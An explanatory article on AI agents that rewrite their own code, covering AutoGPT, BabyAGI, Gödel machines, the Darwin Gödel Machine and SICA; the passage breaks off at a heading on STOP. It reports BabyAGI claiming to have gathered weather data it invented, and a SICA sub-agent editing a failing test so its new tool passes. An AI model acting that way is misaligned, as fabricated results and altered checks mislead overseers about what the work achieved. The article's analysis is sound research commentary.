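# Self-improving AI agents that rewrite their own code, and how they compare with static language models

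## Language models, agents and the meaning of self-improvement

A self-improving AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can make lasting changes to itself. Most such agents edit their own source code, which contains the instructions, tools and control logic through which they use the model. The model itself usually stays as its developer released it. Interest in these programs grew in 2023 with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which ran a model in a loop but mostly did not change their own code. It grew again in 2025 and 2026 with coding agents that rewrite themselves, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Judging what the rewriting adds requires knowing which parts of such a system can change and which changes count as self-improvement.

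### What training sets and use leaves alone

A language model is a very large formula. Its input is a stretch of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers in the formula. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. During training a computer feeds real text into the formula and compares the prediction with the token that in fact came next. Writing θ for all the weights together, the error at one point in the text is

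L(θ) = −log p_θ(next token | text so far),

which is small if the formula gave the right token a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the direction in which a small nudge would reduce the error, and the training program takes a step that way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the size of the step. It does this over and over, on an enormous quantity of text. Later rounds of training, which turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant, replace the error with other scores, such as a person's preference between two answers or whether a piece of code passed its tests. They still work by nudging weights.

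In ordinary use, a language model computes probabilities for the next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. Unlike training, this process doesn't compute an error or change the model's weights. A user's correction in one conversation therefore has no effect on a new one, unless the developer collects such conversations and trains a new version of the model on them. For this reason, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a "stateless inference engine".

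Text in the prompt can nonetheless change what a frozen model does, sometimes a great deal. The model's output probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, so a user who pastes in the manual for a programming library that did not exist at training time will often get working code for it. Many systems automate this step with a search program that finds relevant notes or documents and places them before the question. Ren and colleagues liken the effect to a temporary change to the weights, since the intermediate results that the model computes from the prompt shape all its later output. But the stored weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the text is removed.

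### The scaffold

On its own, a language model turns text into more text and retains nothing. A program around it, called a scaffold or, by some engineers, a harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a request to open a file or run a command, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

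Ren and colleagues write the whole agent as

A = (θ, Σ),

with θ for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. They split the scaffold further, Σ = (p, m, T, g): standing instructions p, memory m together with the rules for storing and retrieving it, tools T, and whatever control logic g remains, such as the order of steps or a limit on what the agent may touch. Outside the pair they place a working state X, the plans, error messages and half-finished reasoning of the task in hand, which the system normally throws away when the task ends. The notation is modest, but it settles a question that talk of "learning" agents tends to blur. A lasting change to the agent has to be a change in θ or in Σ. A change in X does not last.

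### Four things called self-improvement

Suppose a coding assistant has one tool for reading code, and the tool can only print whole files. A user asks it to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program. The faulty function is deep inside a 9,000-line file, and the printout leaves almost no room in the prompt for anything else. The assistant edits the wrong function, and the tests fail.

The simplest remedy is to try again. The scaffold adds the error message to the text, and the model produces another patch, which may well work. Only X has changed, so when the assistant gets another long file next week, it starts from the same printout and is liable to make the same mistake.

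The assistant can instead save a note saying that the file is too long to print and that it should search for the function name before opening it. The scaffold stores the note in m and inserts it into later prompts where it looks relevant. The gain can then last beyond the task, but only if the search program finds the note and the model acts on it. The tool itself has not improved.

A more thorough fix is for the assistant to open its own source code and add two settings to the viewing tool, a first line and a last line. From then on, it can view sixty lines of any file in any project. This changes T, and therefore Σ, but leaves the weights unchanged. Most of the literature on self-rewriting agents deals with this kind of change.

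Finally, someone could change θ by retraining the model, for instance on records of sessions in which the assistant searched first and then opened the right passage. The habit would then show up even under a scaffold that has neither the note nor the better tool. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slower, more expensive and harder to undo than scaffold changes, but also more stable and wider in effect. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that the further into the system a lesson goes, the more decisions it can influence and the harder it becomes to trace or reverse.

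All four are sometimes called self-improvement, as is the assistant's work on other programs, which has an even weaker claim to the term. When the assistant repairs the invoicing program, it improves that program but not itself. Zhou and colleagues put AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, in this category because it optimizes the task's program. They set four conditions for a coding agent to count as self-evolving. The change must affect an identifiable part of the agent, the system must generate it from its own coding experience, later work must actually use it, and that use must make the agent more capable, reliable or efficient. Merely storing a note fails the third condition. A note that the assistant uses but that misleads it fails the fourth.

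Testing that last condition requires measurement, most of which comes from three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, checked by human reviewers. For each one, the agent must change the project's code so that tests it has not seen will pass. SWE-bench Pro has the same form but covers a wider range of projects and has longer tasks, which typically need changes across several files. Polyglot has 225 difficult programming exercises in six languages (C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust), which are much smaller in scope than repairs to a large project. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses all three benchmarks while holding θ fixed, so any difference between the first agent and the last must come from Σ or from chance.

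### When improvement is recursive

A better score on such a benchmark is evidence of a better agent. A change is recursive if it also persists and makes the next improvement easier to produce.

The rewritten viewing tool may help with further improvements to the assistant, depending on which program makes them. If the assistant edits its own source code, and that code includes long files, the new tool may help with its next edit to itself as much as with invoices. If a separate program, which engineers wrote and nobody alters, proposes all the changes, the same tool makes the assistant better at its tasks but does not change how well that program proposes changes.

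Repetition therefore does not amount to recursion. If the fixed proposer tries twenty edits in each round and the system keeps the best one, the assistant's score might rise from 30 to 55 per cent after ten rounds. This gain is real and possibly valuable, but the proposer has not changed. If the engineers ran it on the original assistant again, it would do about as well as it did before. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, state that repeated optimization does not by itself establish recursive improvement. Faster gains in later rounds would not establish it either, because an early edit may have removed an obstacle that was hiding the value of several others.

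Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, turn the distinction into an experiment they call a swap test. It compares an early and a later version of the improver, meaning whatever proposes changes. Each version gets the same starting agent and the same budget, and the agents they produce are compared on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes. If the later version produces better agents, the improver has improved. Both versions must start from the same agent, because otherwise the later one could look better merely because it inherited a better agent, or worse because its predecessors had already made the easy changes. A loop with a fixed improver can produce a better final agent, show gains that build up from round to round, and do so again when rerun, without passing this test.

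Few researchers have compared improvers from the same starting point and with the same budget. Of the 26 studies in Chen and colleagues' sample that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 match both conditions. The other 22 claims may still be true, but most rest on evidence that would look much the same if they were false.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also uses a weaker test, which is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. An agent that rewrites its own procedure for proposing edits passes this test even if the new procedure is worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, grades the two standards separately. A retry is L0 and a retained gain is L1. L2 requires that the system's revisions to its own improvement process persist and govern later updates, and L3 requires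 that the revised process do better under controlled conditions. The larger claims about self-improvement depend on the stronger standard, because they concern what happens when gains lead to further gains.

### Good's argument and the dispute over the term

The larger claims go back to an essay by the mathematician I. J. Good from 1965 or 1966 (sources differ). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He therefore remarked that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

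The first better machine follows easily from Good's definition, but an intelligence explosion requires further assumptions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process with three quantities: how much a gain in capability adds to the productivity of further research, how long that takes, and how quickly improvements become harder to find as capability rises. If the difficulty grows faster than the returns, each generation may well be better than the last, but by a smaller margin. Good's premises do not determine whether the difficulty or the returns grow faster.

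Good's machine designs other machines, so his argument also contains no program that edits itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, used it to mean an increase in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives a definition closer to Good's, in which an AI system designs and creates a better one, which creates an even better one, and so on. The definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) has weaker requirements than either. A system need only take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version in its later work and later improvement.

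The companies that build the largest models also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some include any contribution by AI to improving models, while others include only work that AI carries out with full autonomy, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Under the broader definition, self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the stricter definition, which requires a system to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and acknowledges that no system does so yet. Anthropic claims that Claude leads a quarter of its research, which would count as recursive self-improvement under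 the broader definition but not the stricter one.

Much of this disagreement comes from conflating two questions, how much of the work people still do and whether each improvement helps bring about the next. A fixed proposer that runs all weekend unsupervised is highly autonomous but not recursive. A team of engineers who use a model to build better research tools, and then use those tools to build a better model, may be in a recursive process with people at every stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts such mixed research arrangements as possible cases of recursive improvement, and reserves the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case where AI does most of the work with little human direction. It adds that more participation by AI does not prove that a process is self-sustaining. This distinction seems right, and it lets researchers look for evidence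 on each question separately.

Mixed cases make it hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement is, a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. For the coding assistant, the obvious answer is the pair (θ, Σ). But when the assistant rewrites its viewing tool, most of its skill in doing so comes from the weights θ, which a company trained at great expense and which the rewriting never changes. If the self is only the scaffold Σ, something outside the self is doing the improving. If it also includes the weights, most of the self stays the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* instead takes the whole system of AI research and development as its unit, including the processes that train, evaluate and deploy new models. This wider boundary completes the loop, but the "self" then includes a good part of an industry.

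Salvaggio worries about closed systems that feed on their own output. He argues that they behave like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, and that recursion will amplify something useful only if varied input keeps coming in. The comparison fits a model that grades its own answers better than it fits a coding agent, which gets new information from outside whenever a compiler rejects its code or a test fails. But people chose those tests, so where one draws the boundary of the system determines how much of the improvement to credit to the system and how much to the people who decided what would count as better.

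In September 2026, Duan and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions proposed five levels of AI self-improvement in an arXiv preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*. At the first level, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, the system carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the second, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At the later levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment, and at the fifth it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes that the work has not been peer reviewed.

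The lower levels of this scale mostly track autonomy, meaning who picks the method and who gathers the experience. Only the fifth level concerns recursion in the sense of the swap test, and a system could in principle refine its methods without first taking over all the decisions covered by the lower levels. An agent that edits its own viewing tool on its designers' instructions would rank near the bottom, however large the gain. Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the levels to limit their claims. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which builds reusable skills for robots, places its improvement loop at the first three levels and explicitly does not claim the fifth.

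## How AutoGPT and BabyAGI work

AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared within days of each other in the spring of 2023. Both ran a fixed language model in a loop to pursue a goal that a user typed in. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) traces their origins. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the small software company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to GitHub on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, might be able to run the whole company. He tweeted a prototype, and a friend named it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence. Nakajima wrote in the code's README file, which survives in a copy on GitHub, that he did not mean to imply that the program was AGI.

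AutoGPT and BabyAGI both run a language model in a loop, where its answer to one prompt helps determine the next prompt. Whether either program improved itself depends on what changes from one pass to the next.

### AutoGPT's loop

Before the loop starts, AutoGPT turns the user's request into a role with goals. In *Decoding Auto-GPT*, Grootendorst traces this process for a request for a vegan chocolate recipe. The program sends the request to GPT-4 with a sample answer to imitate and instructions to invent a fitting name ending in "GPT" and write five goals. GPT-4 returns a description of a "RecipeGPT". The program then includes this description in every prompt, because the model retains nothing between calls.

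Each pass begins with a new prompt. Most of the prompt stays the same from pass to pass: the role and goals, constraints, available commands and resources, instructions for the model to evaluate its own performance, and the reply format. The resources include GPT-3.5 agents that GPT-4 can give simple tasks to. A summary of what the agent has done so far follows the fixed text. On the first pass, this summary is "I was created". The prompt ends with a request to choose the next command.

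The model has to reply in JSON, a notation for labelled data that other programs can read. In outline, a reply to the recipe prompt might look like this:

```
thoughts:   I need to know which vegan chocolate recipes people like
reasoning:  a popular recipe is a safer starting point than an invented one
plan:       search the web, compare recipes, write a new one to a file
criticism:  I should not rely on a single website
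speak:      I will look for popular recipes first
command:    web search, "popular vegan chocolate recipes"
```

The command comes last so that the plan and criticism already written can influence which command the model picks. Grootendorst identifies the format as an extension of ReAct (short for "reason and act"), a prompting method in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and claims that this tends to produce more accurate answers than asking a question directly.

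AutoGPT's self-criticism is limited because the same model writes it in the same reply as the command. The command hasn't run yet, so the criticism can't take its result into account. A 2023 review of AutoGPT's code in the newsletter sudoapps left open whether the self-evaluation instructions improved the output at all.

Once the reply is complete, ordinary code reads the JSON, finds the name of the command and runs the function that AutoGPT's developers wrote for it. For a web search, the function saves the main text of a page to a file. If the reply doesn't follow the format, the program has no command to run, which is why sudoapps considers parsing replies probably the most important part of the system. In informal tests, GPT-3.5 mostly kept to a fixed format but made occasional mistakes.

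AutoGPT then stores what happened. It converts the prompt and the output into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A separate model computes it, and does so in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. A program can then measure how far apart two texts are in meaning by comparing their lists u and v number by number, for instance as

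d(u, v)² = Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)².

A vector store is a database that keeps texts together with lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the texts whose lists are nearest to that of a query. For the query "vegan chocolate", a note about dairy-free truffles would be much nearer than a note about tax returns, even though it shares no words with the query. AutoGPT could use several vector stores, including the commercial service Pinecone and plain local storage.

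On the next pass, the program retrieves some of this material and adds it to the prompt. Accounts of the retrieval differ, perhaps because the code was changing quickly. According to sudoapps, the program searched for entries relevant to the current session and inserted them as a reminder of past events, along with as much of the conversation as fit within the model's limit. Grootendorst writes that it retrieved the steps taken so far and had GPT-4 condense them into the summary.

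The loop runs until the user interrupts it or the model issues a command called "task_completed". The model issues that command based on a summary it may have written itself, and there is no separate check of whether the recipe exists or is any good.

### BabyAGI's queue and its three calls

BabyAGI is much smaller. According to Nakajima's README, it has 140 lines, 105 of them code. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had copied his own working day, in which he starts with the first task on his list, adds tasks as they come up, and reorders the list at night. The program does the same with a queue, a list from which it always takes the first task.

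In each round, the program makes three calls to the language model, each with a different prompt. The execution call contains the objective, the current task and some context from earlier rounds, and the model returns a result. The program saves this result in a vector store before making the next call. The task-creation call contains the result, the tasks still in the queue and an instruction to propose new tasks that do not overlap with the queued ones. The prioritization call contains the whole queue, which the model returns as a numbered list in a new order.

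LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reimplements the loop with LangChain, an open-source toolkit for chaining prompts together. In simplified form, its code does this:

```
queue ← ["Make a todo list"]
repeat:
    task    ← take the first task from queue
    context ← names of up to 5 earlier tasks, found by
              comparing their stored results with objective
    result  ← MODEL(execute; objective, context, task)
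    save result in the vector store under the name of task
    new     ← MODEL(create; objective, task, result, queue)
    queue   ← queue + new
    queue   ← MODEL(prioritize; objective, queue)
```

Nakajima's README describes the vector store as a way to store and retrieve task results, and this code does search the results by comparing the embedding of each one with the embedding of the objective. But it then puts only the names of the matching tasks into the prompt. The prompt might show that an earlier call dealt with the temperature forecast, for example, without including the forecast. techy8855, a Korean blog that explains Nakajima's own script, similarly describes its context step as telling the model which problems it has already dealt with. The search also uses the same query in every round, because the objective never changes. Once the store holds more than five results, the name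 of a recent and important task gets into the context only if its result is closer to the objective than the older ones are.

The prioritization call can drop tasks as well as reorder them. Its prompt includes an instruction not to remove any, but the program replaces the old queue with whatever list the model returns. A task is lost if the model omits it or writes it on a line without a number and a full stop.

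### Two rounds of a weather report

LangChain's guide includes a short run with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". The program prints the queue only at the start of each round, so the two task-creation rows in the table below are reconstructions that assume the prioritization call neither added nor dropped tasks. Task names are shortened.

| Call | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 1 make a to-do list |
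| Round 1, execution | empty |
| Round 1, task creation (reconstructed) | five new tasks, order unknown |
| Round 1, prioritization | 2 temperature range; 3 precipitation; 4 write report; 5 current weather; 6 publish |
| Round 2, execution | 3 precipitation; 4 write report; 5 current weather; 6 publish |
| Round 2, task creation (reconstructed) | the same four, followed by average temperature, chance of rain, warnings, past weather, and comparison with past weather |
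| Round 2, prioritization | 3 current weather; 4 average temperature; 5 chance of rain; 6 warnings; 7 past weather; 8 comparison with past weather; 9 precipitation; 10 write report; 11 publish |

When asked for a to-do list in the first round, the model gave four steps, from checking the temperature range to publishing the report. The task-creation call turned these into tasks and added tasks for precipitation and current conditions. The resulting order is slightly odd because it puts writing the report before checking the current weather.

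In the second round, the execution call got the task of gathering the expected temperature range. The model replied that it had gathered the data and that temperatures would run from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but it had gathered nothing, because this version of BabyAGI has no web search or other source of weather data. LangChain's guide describes the program as one that can "pretend to execute tasks". The task-creation call used the reply as if it were real data and proposed follow-up tasks such as calculating the average temperature and comparing the range with the historical average. It also proposed finding the probability of precipitation, although a task about precipitation was already waiting.

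The second prioritization call corrected the earlier order by putting the current weather ahead of the report, but the report had moved from third place in the queue to eighth. LangChain had limited the run to three rounds, so the run ended after one more task, without a weather report.

### Where the failures came from

The four common complaints about these programs were that they invented results, lost track of earlier work, repeated the same steps and ran up bills. Each problem comes from particular steps of the loop, and the weather run shows most of them on a small scale.

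Invented results come from the execution call. Its prompt describes the model as an AI that performs one task and leaves a space for the response, and the most likely text to follow a request for a forecast is a forecast. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a later documentation page, notes that without tools the program makes a list of tasks but gets no concrete results when it executes them. With tools, the execution call can use a search to find real figures. AutoGPT had such tools from its early days, but they help only when the model uses them. Neither program has a later step that would catch an invented result, so once the made-up temperatures were in the store, the program treated them like real ones.

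In the third round of the weather run, the model contradicted itself because of lost context. It gave the expected range as 60 to 70 degrees, after giving 55 to 68 in the previous round. Its prompt listed the temperature task as completed but left out the figures, so the model made up new ones. A longer context might well have prevented the contradiction, though both ranges would still have been fictitious. AutoGPT loses information at different points. Its summaries omit details by design, a search may miss the relevant entry, and the oldest parts of the conversation drop out when the text exceeds the model's limit.

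Both programs go in circles partly because they lose context. BabyAGI's task-creation prompt includes only the unfinished tasks and the one that has just ended, so the model can propose tasks that the program finished several rounds ago. In AutoGPT, if the summary omits a command's failure, the next prompt is nearly the same as the last one, and the model will probably choose the same command. Neither program has an independent test for completion, which makes the repetition worse. LangChain's code stops after a preset number of rounds, but runs indefinitely if no number is set.

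The cost follows from all this, because OpenAI charged users for every call. BabyAGI makes three calls to the language model per round, so n rounds take 3n calls. The calls also get longer. If each round completes one task and creates c new ones, the length of the queue after n rounds is

1 + n(c − 1),

which grows without limit whenever c is larger than one. In the weather run the queue went from one task to five and then to nine, which fits c = 5. At that rate it would hold 81 tasks after twenty rounds. Two of the three prompts in each round contain the queue, so the total amount of queue text that the user pays for grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Nakajima's first post on the system, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, which GPT-4 wrote from his code, already mentions the risk that the program might create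 tasks faster than it completes them.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn in April 2023 that accidental charges were the most immediate danger from such agents. AutoGPT's developers tried to limit these charges by warning the agent in its prompt that every command has a cost and instructing it to use as few steps as possible, but such an instruction does little when the agent can't detect that it is repeating itself. The program also kept an estimate of what it had spent.

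It is harder to establish how often the programs succeeded despite these problems. One programmer's impression, reported in the newsletter sudoapps, was that AutoGPT gave better results with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but the programmer did not use a fixed set of tasks or count successes. Kahn mentions people who used the programs to look for sales leads, research products and prepare podcasts. Some of them posted videos of successful runs, but the videos don't show how many other runs failed. VIPS's teaching page *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* concludes that the script was poor at real problems but taught thousands of developers how to build an agent. It offers no measurements either. These observations all concern programs and models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current models would do in the same loops.

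### Whether either program rewrote itself

The original BabyAGI rewrote its task list in every round, but it did not rewrite itself. The task list was working state, which the previous section distinguished from the weights and the scaffold. The three prompts, the order of the calls and the code that read the replies stayed the same in every round. If a user restarted the program with a new objective, it began with the same single task.

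If the task "write a better task-creation prompt" had entered the queue, the execution call would have returned a new prompt, possibly a good one. The program would have saved it in the vector store as a result and then called the model with the old prompt, because no step takes text from the store and puts it into the program. Kahn reports that Nakajima's original version did not act on its answers outside the program. Other developers, including a team at LangChain, added that ability later.

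LangChain describes its guide as help for people who want to create "recursive agents". The program is recursive only in the sense that each round's output becomes the next round's input. It contains no procedure for improvement that could itself be improved.

The stored results are a less clear case. Nakajima's script keeps them in a database under a name that the user chooses, so a second run under the same name could in principle draw on the first. This would be a lasting change to the agent's memory, like the coding assistant's saved note in the previous section. It would not be very useful, though, because the script retrieves the names of earlier tasks rather than their results.

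Self-modification is a more serious possibility with AutoGPT. Kahn notes that agents of this type can both write and execute code, and that several people had used them to develop, test and debug software autonomously. AutoGPT's source code consists of ordinary text files, so an agent with access to their folder could have edited one if its goal gave it a reason to. This would count as self-modification only if the program then restarted or reloaded the file, so that its later work ran on the new version.

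The standard loop has no step for rewriting the agent's own code. The developers wrote the commands in advance, and the model chose among them. AutoGPT could in principle rewrite itself, but Grootendorst, sudoapps and Kahn, who all describe what it did in 2023, report no run in which it edited its own source and then continued on the edited version. Grootendorst mentions that its goals could change later, but a new goal adds a line to the prompt without changing the code.

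### What the projects became

AutoGPT moved toward becoming a product. On 20 September 2024, its developers moved the original agent into a folder named "classic" and gave the name "autogpt_platform" to a newer system that had been in their research folder, according to a copy of the repository on GitLink (2024). The project's current description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT*, calls it a platform for creating, deploying and managing agents that automate workflows. The developers no longer actively maintain the original, according to a copy of its README on Hugging Face. None of these changes involved self-rewriting, since people build the agents that the platform runs.

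After the original BabyAGI, Nakajima moved towards agents that change themselves, publishing a series of variants with animal and fantasy names in alphabetical order. The agent directory E2B describes one of them, BabyFoxAGI, as having self-improving task lists. At the end of a run, the program stores a reflection on how it went, and at the start of a later run it retrieves the most relevant reflection to guide the new list. Unlike the 2023 queue, this memory lasts beyond the task. E2B claims that the lists slowly get better but gives no measurements. The previous variant, BabyElfAGI, could create new skills and, according to E2B, "read, write, and review its own code". The listing does not include how much of its own code BabyElfAGI changed in practice, or whether the changes helped.

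In September 2024, Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI and started again under the same name. In the new README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he explains that his attempts to expand BabyAGI had convinced him that the best way to build a general agent was "to build the simplest thing that can build itself". He also cautions that he has never held a job as a developer and that the code is for experiment and discussion.

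The new BabyAGI stores its functions, named pieces of code that each perform one job, in a database. In Nakajima's example on PyPI, the site from which programmers install BabyAGI, a user asks the agent to get the day's score from ESPN and email it to someone. A function named process_user_input first checks whether an existing function can do the job. If none can, it breaks the job into smaller reusable parts, perhaps functions that download a page, find the score in it and send an email. The model writes the missing functions, the program stores them, and a final function combines them. The agent can then reuse the email function for later requests.

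The framework can automatically generate a description and an embedding for each function, so that it can search for functions similar to what a request needs. The 2023 program's vector store held text about finished tasks, whereas a similar search in the new framework finds code that the agent can run.

A second function, self_build, builds tools for tasks that no one has requested yet. The user gives it a description of a person, such as a salesperson at a software company, and the number of tasks to generate. The model generates that many tasks the person might ask an assistant to do, and the program passes each one to process_user_input.

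Nakajima also wrote a smaller program based on the same idea, BabyAGI 2o, which he demonstrated in an interview for Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself*. It writes Python functions while it works on a task and registers them as tools. According to SourcePulse's *babyagi-2o*, it also installs the software packages that the functions need and tries again after errors. Error messages provide a kind of feedback that was missing from the weather run. The agent can learn from them that a function crashed, but not that a function that ran without error did the wrong thing.

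Unlike the 2023 queue, a stored function is a lasting addition to the scaffold, so the new BabyAGI modifies itself, as the coding assistant did with its viewing tool. Nakajima warns on the PyPI page that the generated code is minimal and may need improvement, and that the self-building features may not work as intended. The procedure he describes has no benchmark and does not compare the agent with and without a new function, so it can't show whether the changes improve the agent. A collection that grows by three functions a day may be gaining useful tools or just accumulating near-duplicates that the search has to choose among.

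The changes are also mostly additions. The agent writes new functions but leaves process_user_input, which decides what to write and how to divide it up, as Nakajima wrote it. Good components may still make later functions easier to build. Because the framework can update functions as well as add them, an agent could in principle overwrite the functions it uses to write code, though Nakajima's documentation doesn't describe this happening. The agent would have to treat its existing program as something to repair and have some way to tell whether the repair had worked.

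## How an agent rewrites its own program

The strictest way for an agent to judge a change to its own program is to prove beforehand that the change will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for a program that rewrites itself only when it has such a proof. Several recent agents are inspired by this design, but they test their changes instead of proving that they will help.

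### Switching only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world, such as by steering a robot, and may do this badly at first. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the computer's hardware, the costs and rewards, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code, including the proof searcher. The machine can include a description of its own code because a program can contain a routine that prints its own text.

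The machine tries to maximize its utility u, which in the typical case is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the machine's internal state and Env is the state of its surroundings. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog, and looks for a proof that

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

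The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine runs switchprog, which may overwrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. Otherwise, the machine keeps running its old code and searching. t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch both take time.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of carrying on with the old code, includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would speed the machine up a little but also delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise have found a far better rewrite. Then the left side is smaller than the right, and if the axioms are correct, the machine will find no proof that it should switch. Schmidhuber therefore calls any switch the machine does make globally optimal, given its axioms, its utility function and its initial proof searcher. The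 same proof also covers later self-modifications, because u includes all the reward that follows from them.

Some of these proofs could be easy, because the machine only has to show that making a change is worth more than not making it, without calculating either value. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which will almost certainly save more time than it takes to install. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine has to pass over some rewrites that would help. It also misses rewrites whose proofs are too long to find with its time and memory. Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry anyone, since people can't do much without a proof either. However, engineers routinely adopt unproved changes after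 testing them.

For a system built on a language model, incompleteness is a smaller obstacle than proving how the model will behave. The axioms would have to describe the model, but a scaffold often reaches its model over the internet, with no access to the weights. Even with the weights, the proof would have to establish how the model will use a new tool on bug reports that nobody has written yet, and there is no known way to derive that from billions of weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that even an apparently useful tool, such as one for running tests, may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on the model's training and the task. They conclude that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions.

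### One patch through the cycle

Zhang and colleagues keep the self-rewriting program but replace the proof with a coding benchmark. The first version of their agent had to rewrite a whole file to change any part of it. A later version could replace only a chosen string. The steps below follow their procedure for making such a change to the agent, using an invented failure and simplified code.

The agent first reads its own source code and the logs of its benchmark attempts. Suppose one task required changing one character of a comparison in a 2,000-line file. The model had to write out the whole file, perhaps 20,000 tokens, and it left out a function, so the tests failed.

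From logs like this, the model proposes a feature, in this case an editing tool that replaces one passage. The scaffold then gives the proposal back to the agent as a problem statement, in the same form as a bug report. From here on the job is ordinary coding work, except that the repository contains the agent's own program. The patch might look like this:

```
before:
    edit(path, new_text):
        write new_text to path

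after:
    edit(path, old, new):
        text ← read path
        if old is not in text:          return "not found"
        if old occurs more than once:   return "several matches"
        write text to path, with old replaced by new
        return "done"
```

The agent also has to update the tool's description in its prompt. Otherwise the model will keep calling `edit` with a complete file.

Next the agent checks that the patch runs. It is still running the old code, so if it tests a patch to its edit tool by calling that tool, it gets the old version. In SICA, the system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), a second language model monitors the agent. If the agent tries to test a new tool by calling it directly, the second model has instructions to step in and tell it to launch a fresh copy of itself or write a separate test script.

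Robeyns and colleagues published a log that shows how much such a check can establish. In a session of just over ten minutes, SICA added a tool that summarizes the differences between versions of a file. One sub-agent, a helper with its own prompt and context, spent a minute and a half comparing the scores of earlier versions and choosing the feature. Another wrote the tool and some tests in about five and a half minutes. When the tests failed, it concluded that a test case was wrong and edited it. A third tried to run the whole agent with the new tool, but the command failed after two minutes, so it tested only the tool. The new code evidently ran, but the session did not establish that it made SICA a better programmer.

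Zhang and colleagues test each new version of the agent on ten benchmark tasks to see whether it can still edit code, and on fifty more if it can. They discard versions that don't compile or can no longer edit a codebase, since these could neither solve tasks nor change themselves further. They keep the others, even those that score worse than their parents, in an archive from which later versions can start. Other systems are stricter about what they keep. Self-Harness, described by Zhou and colleagues, groups recurring failures, proposes a small change for each group, and keeps a change only if it passes regression tests, which check that old abilities still work.

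A benchmark score is a much weaker test than Schmidhuber's inequality. It measures how well a version does on a sample of tasks today, whereas the inequality also covers every later rewrite. To bridge this gap, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. This is plausible for the string-replacement patch, for the same reason as for the viewing tool in the first section. But the assumption doesn't always hold. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) cites earlier work which found that an agent's current score can be a poor guide to how much further it can improve itself.

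### STOP: scoring the improver by its results

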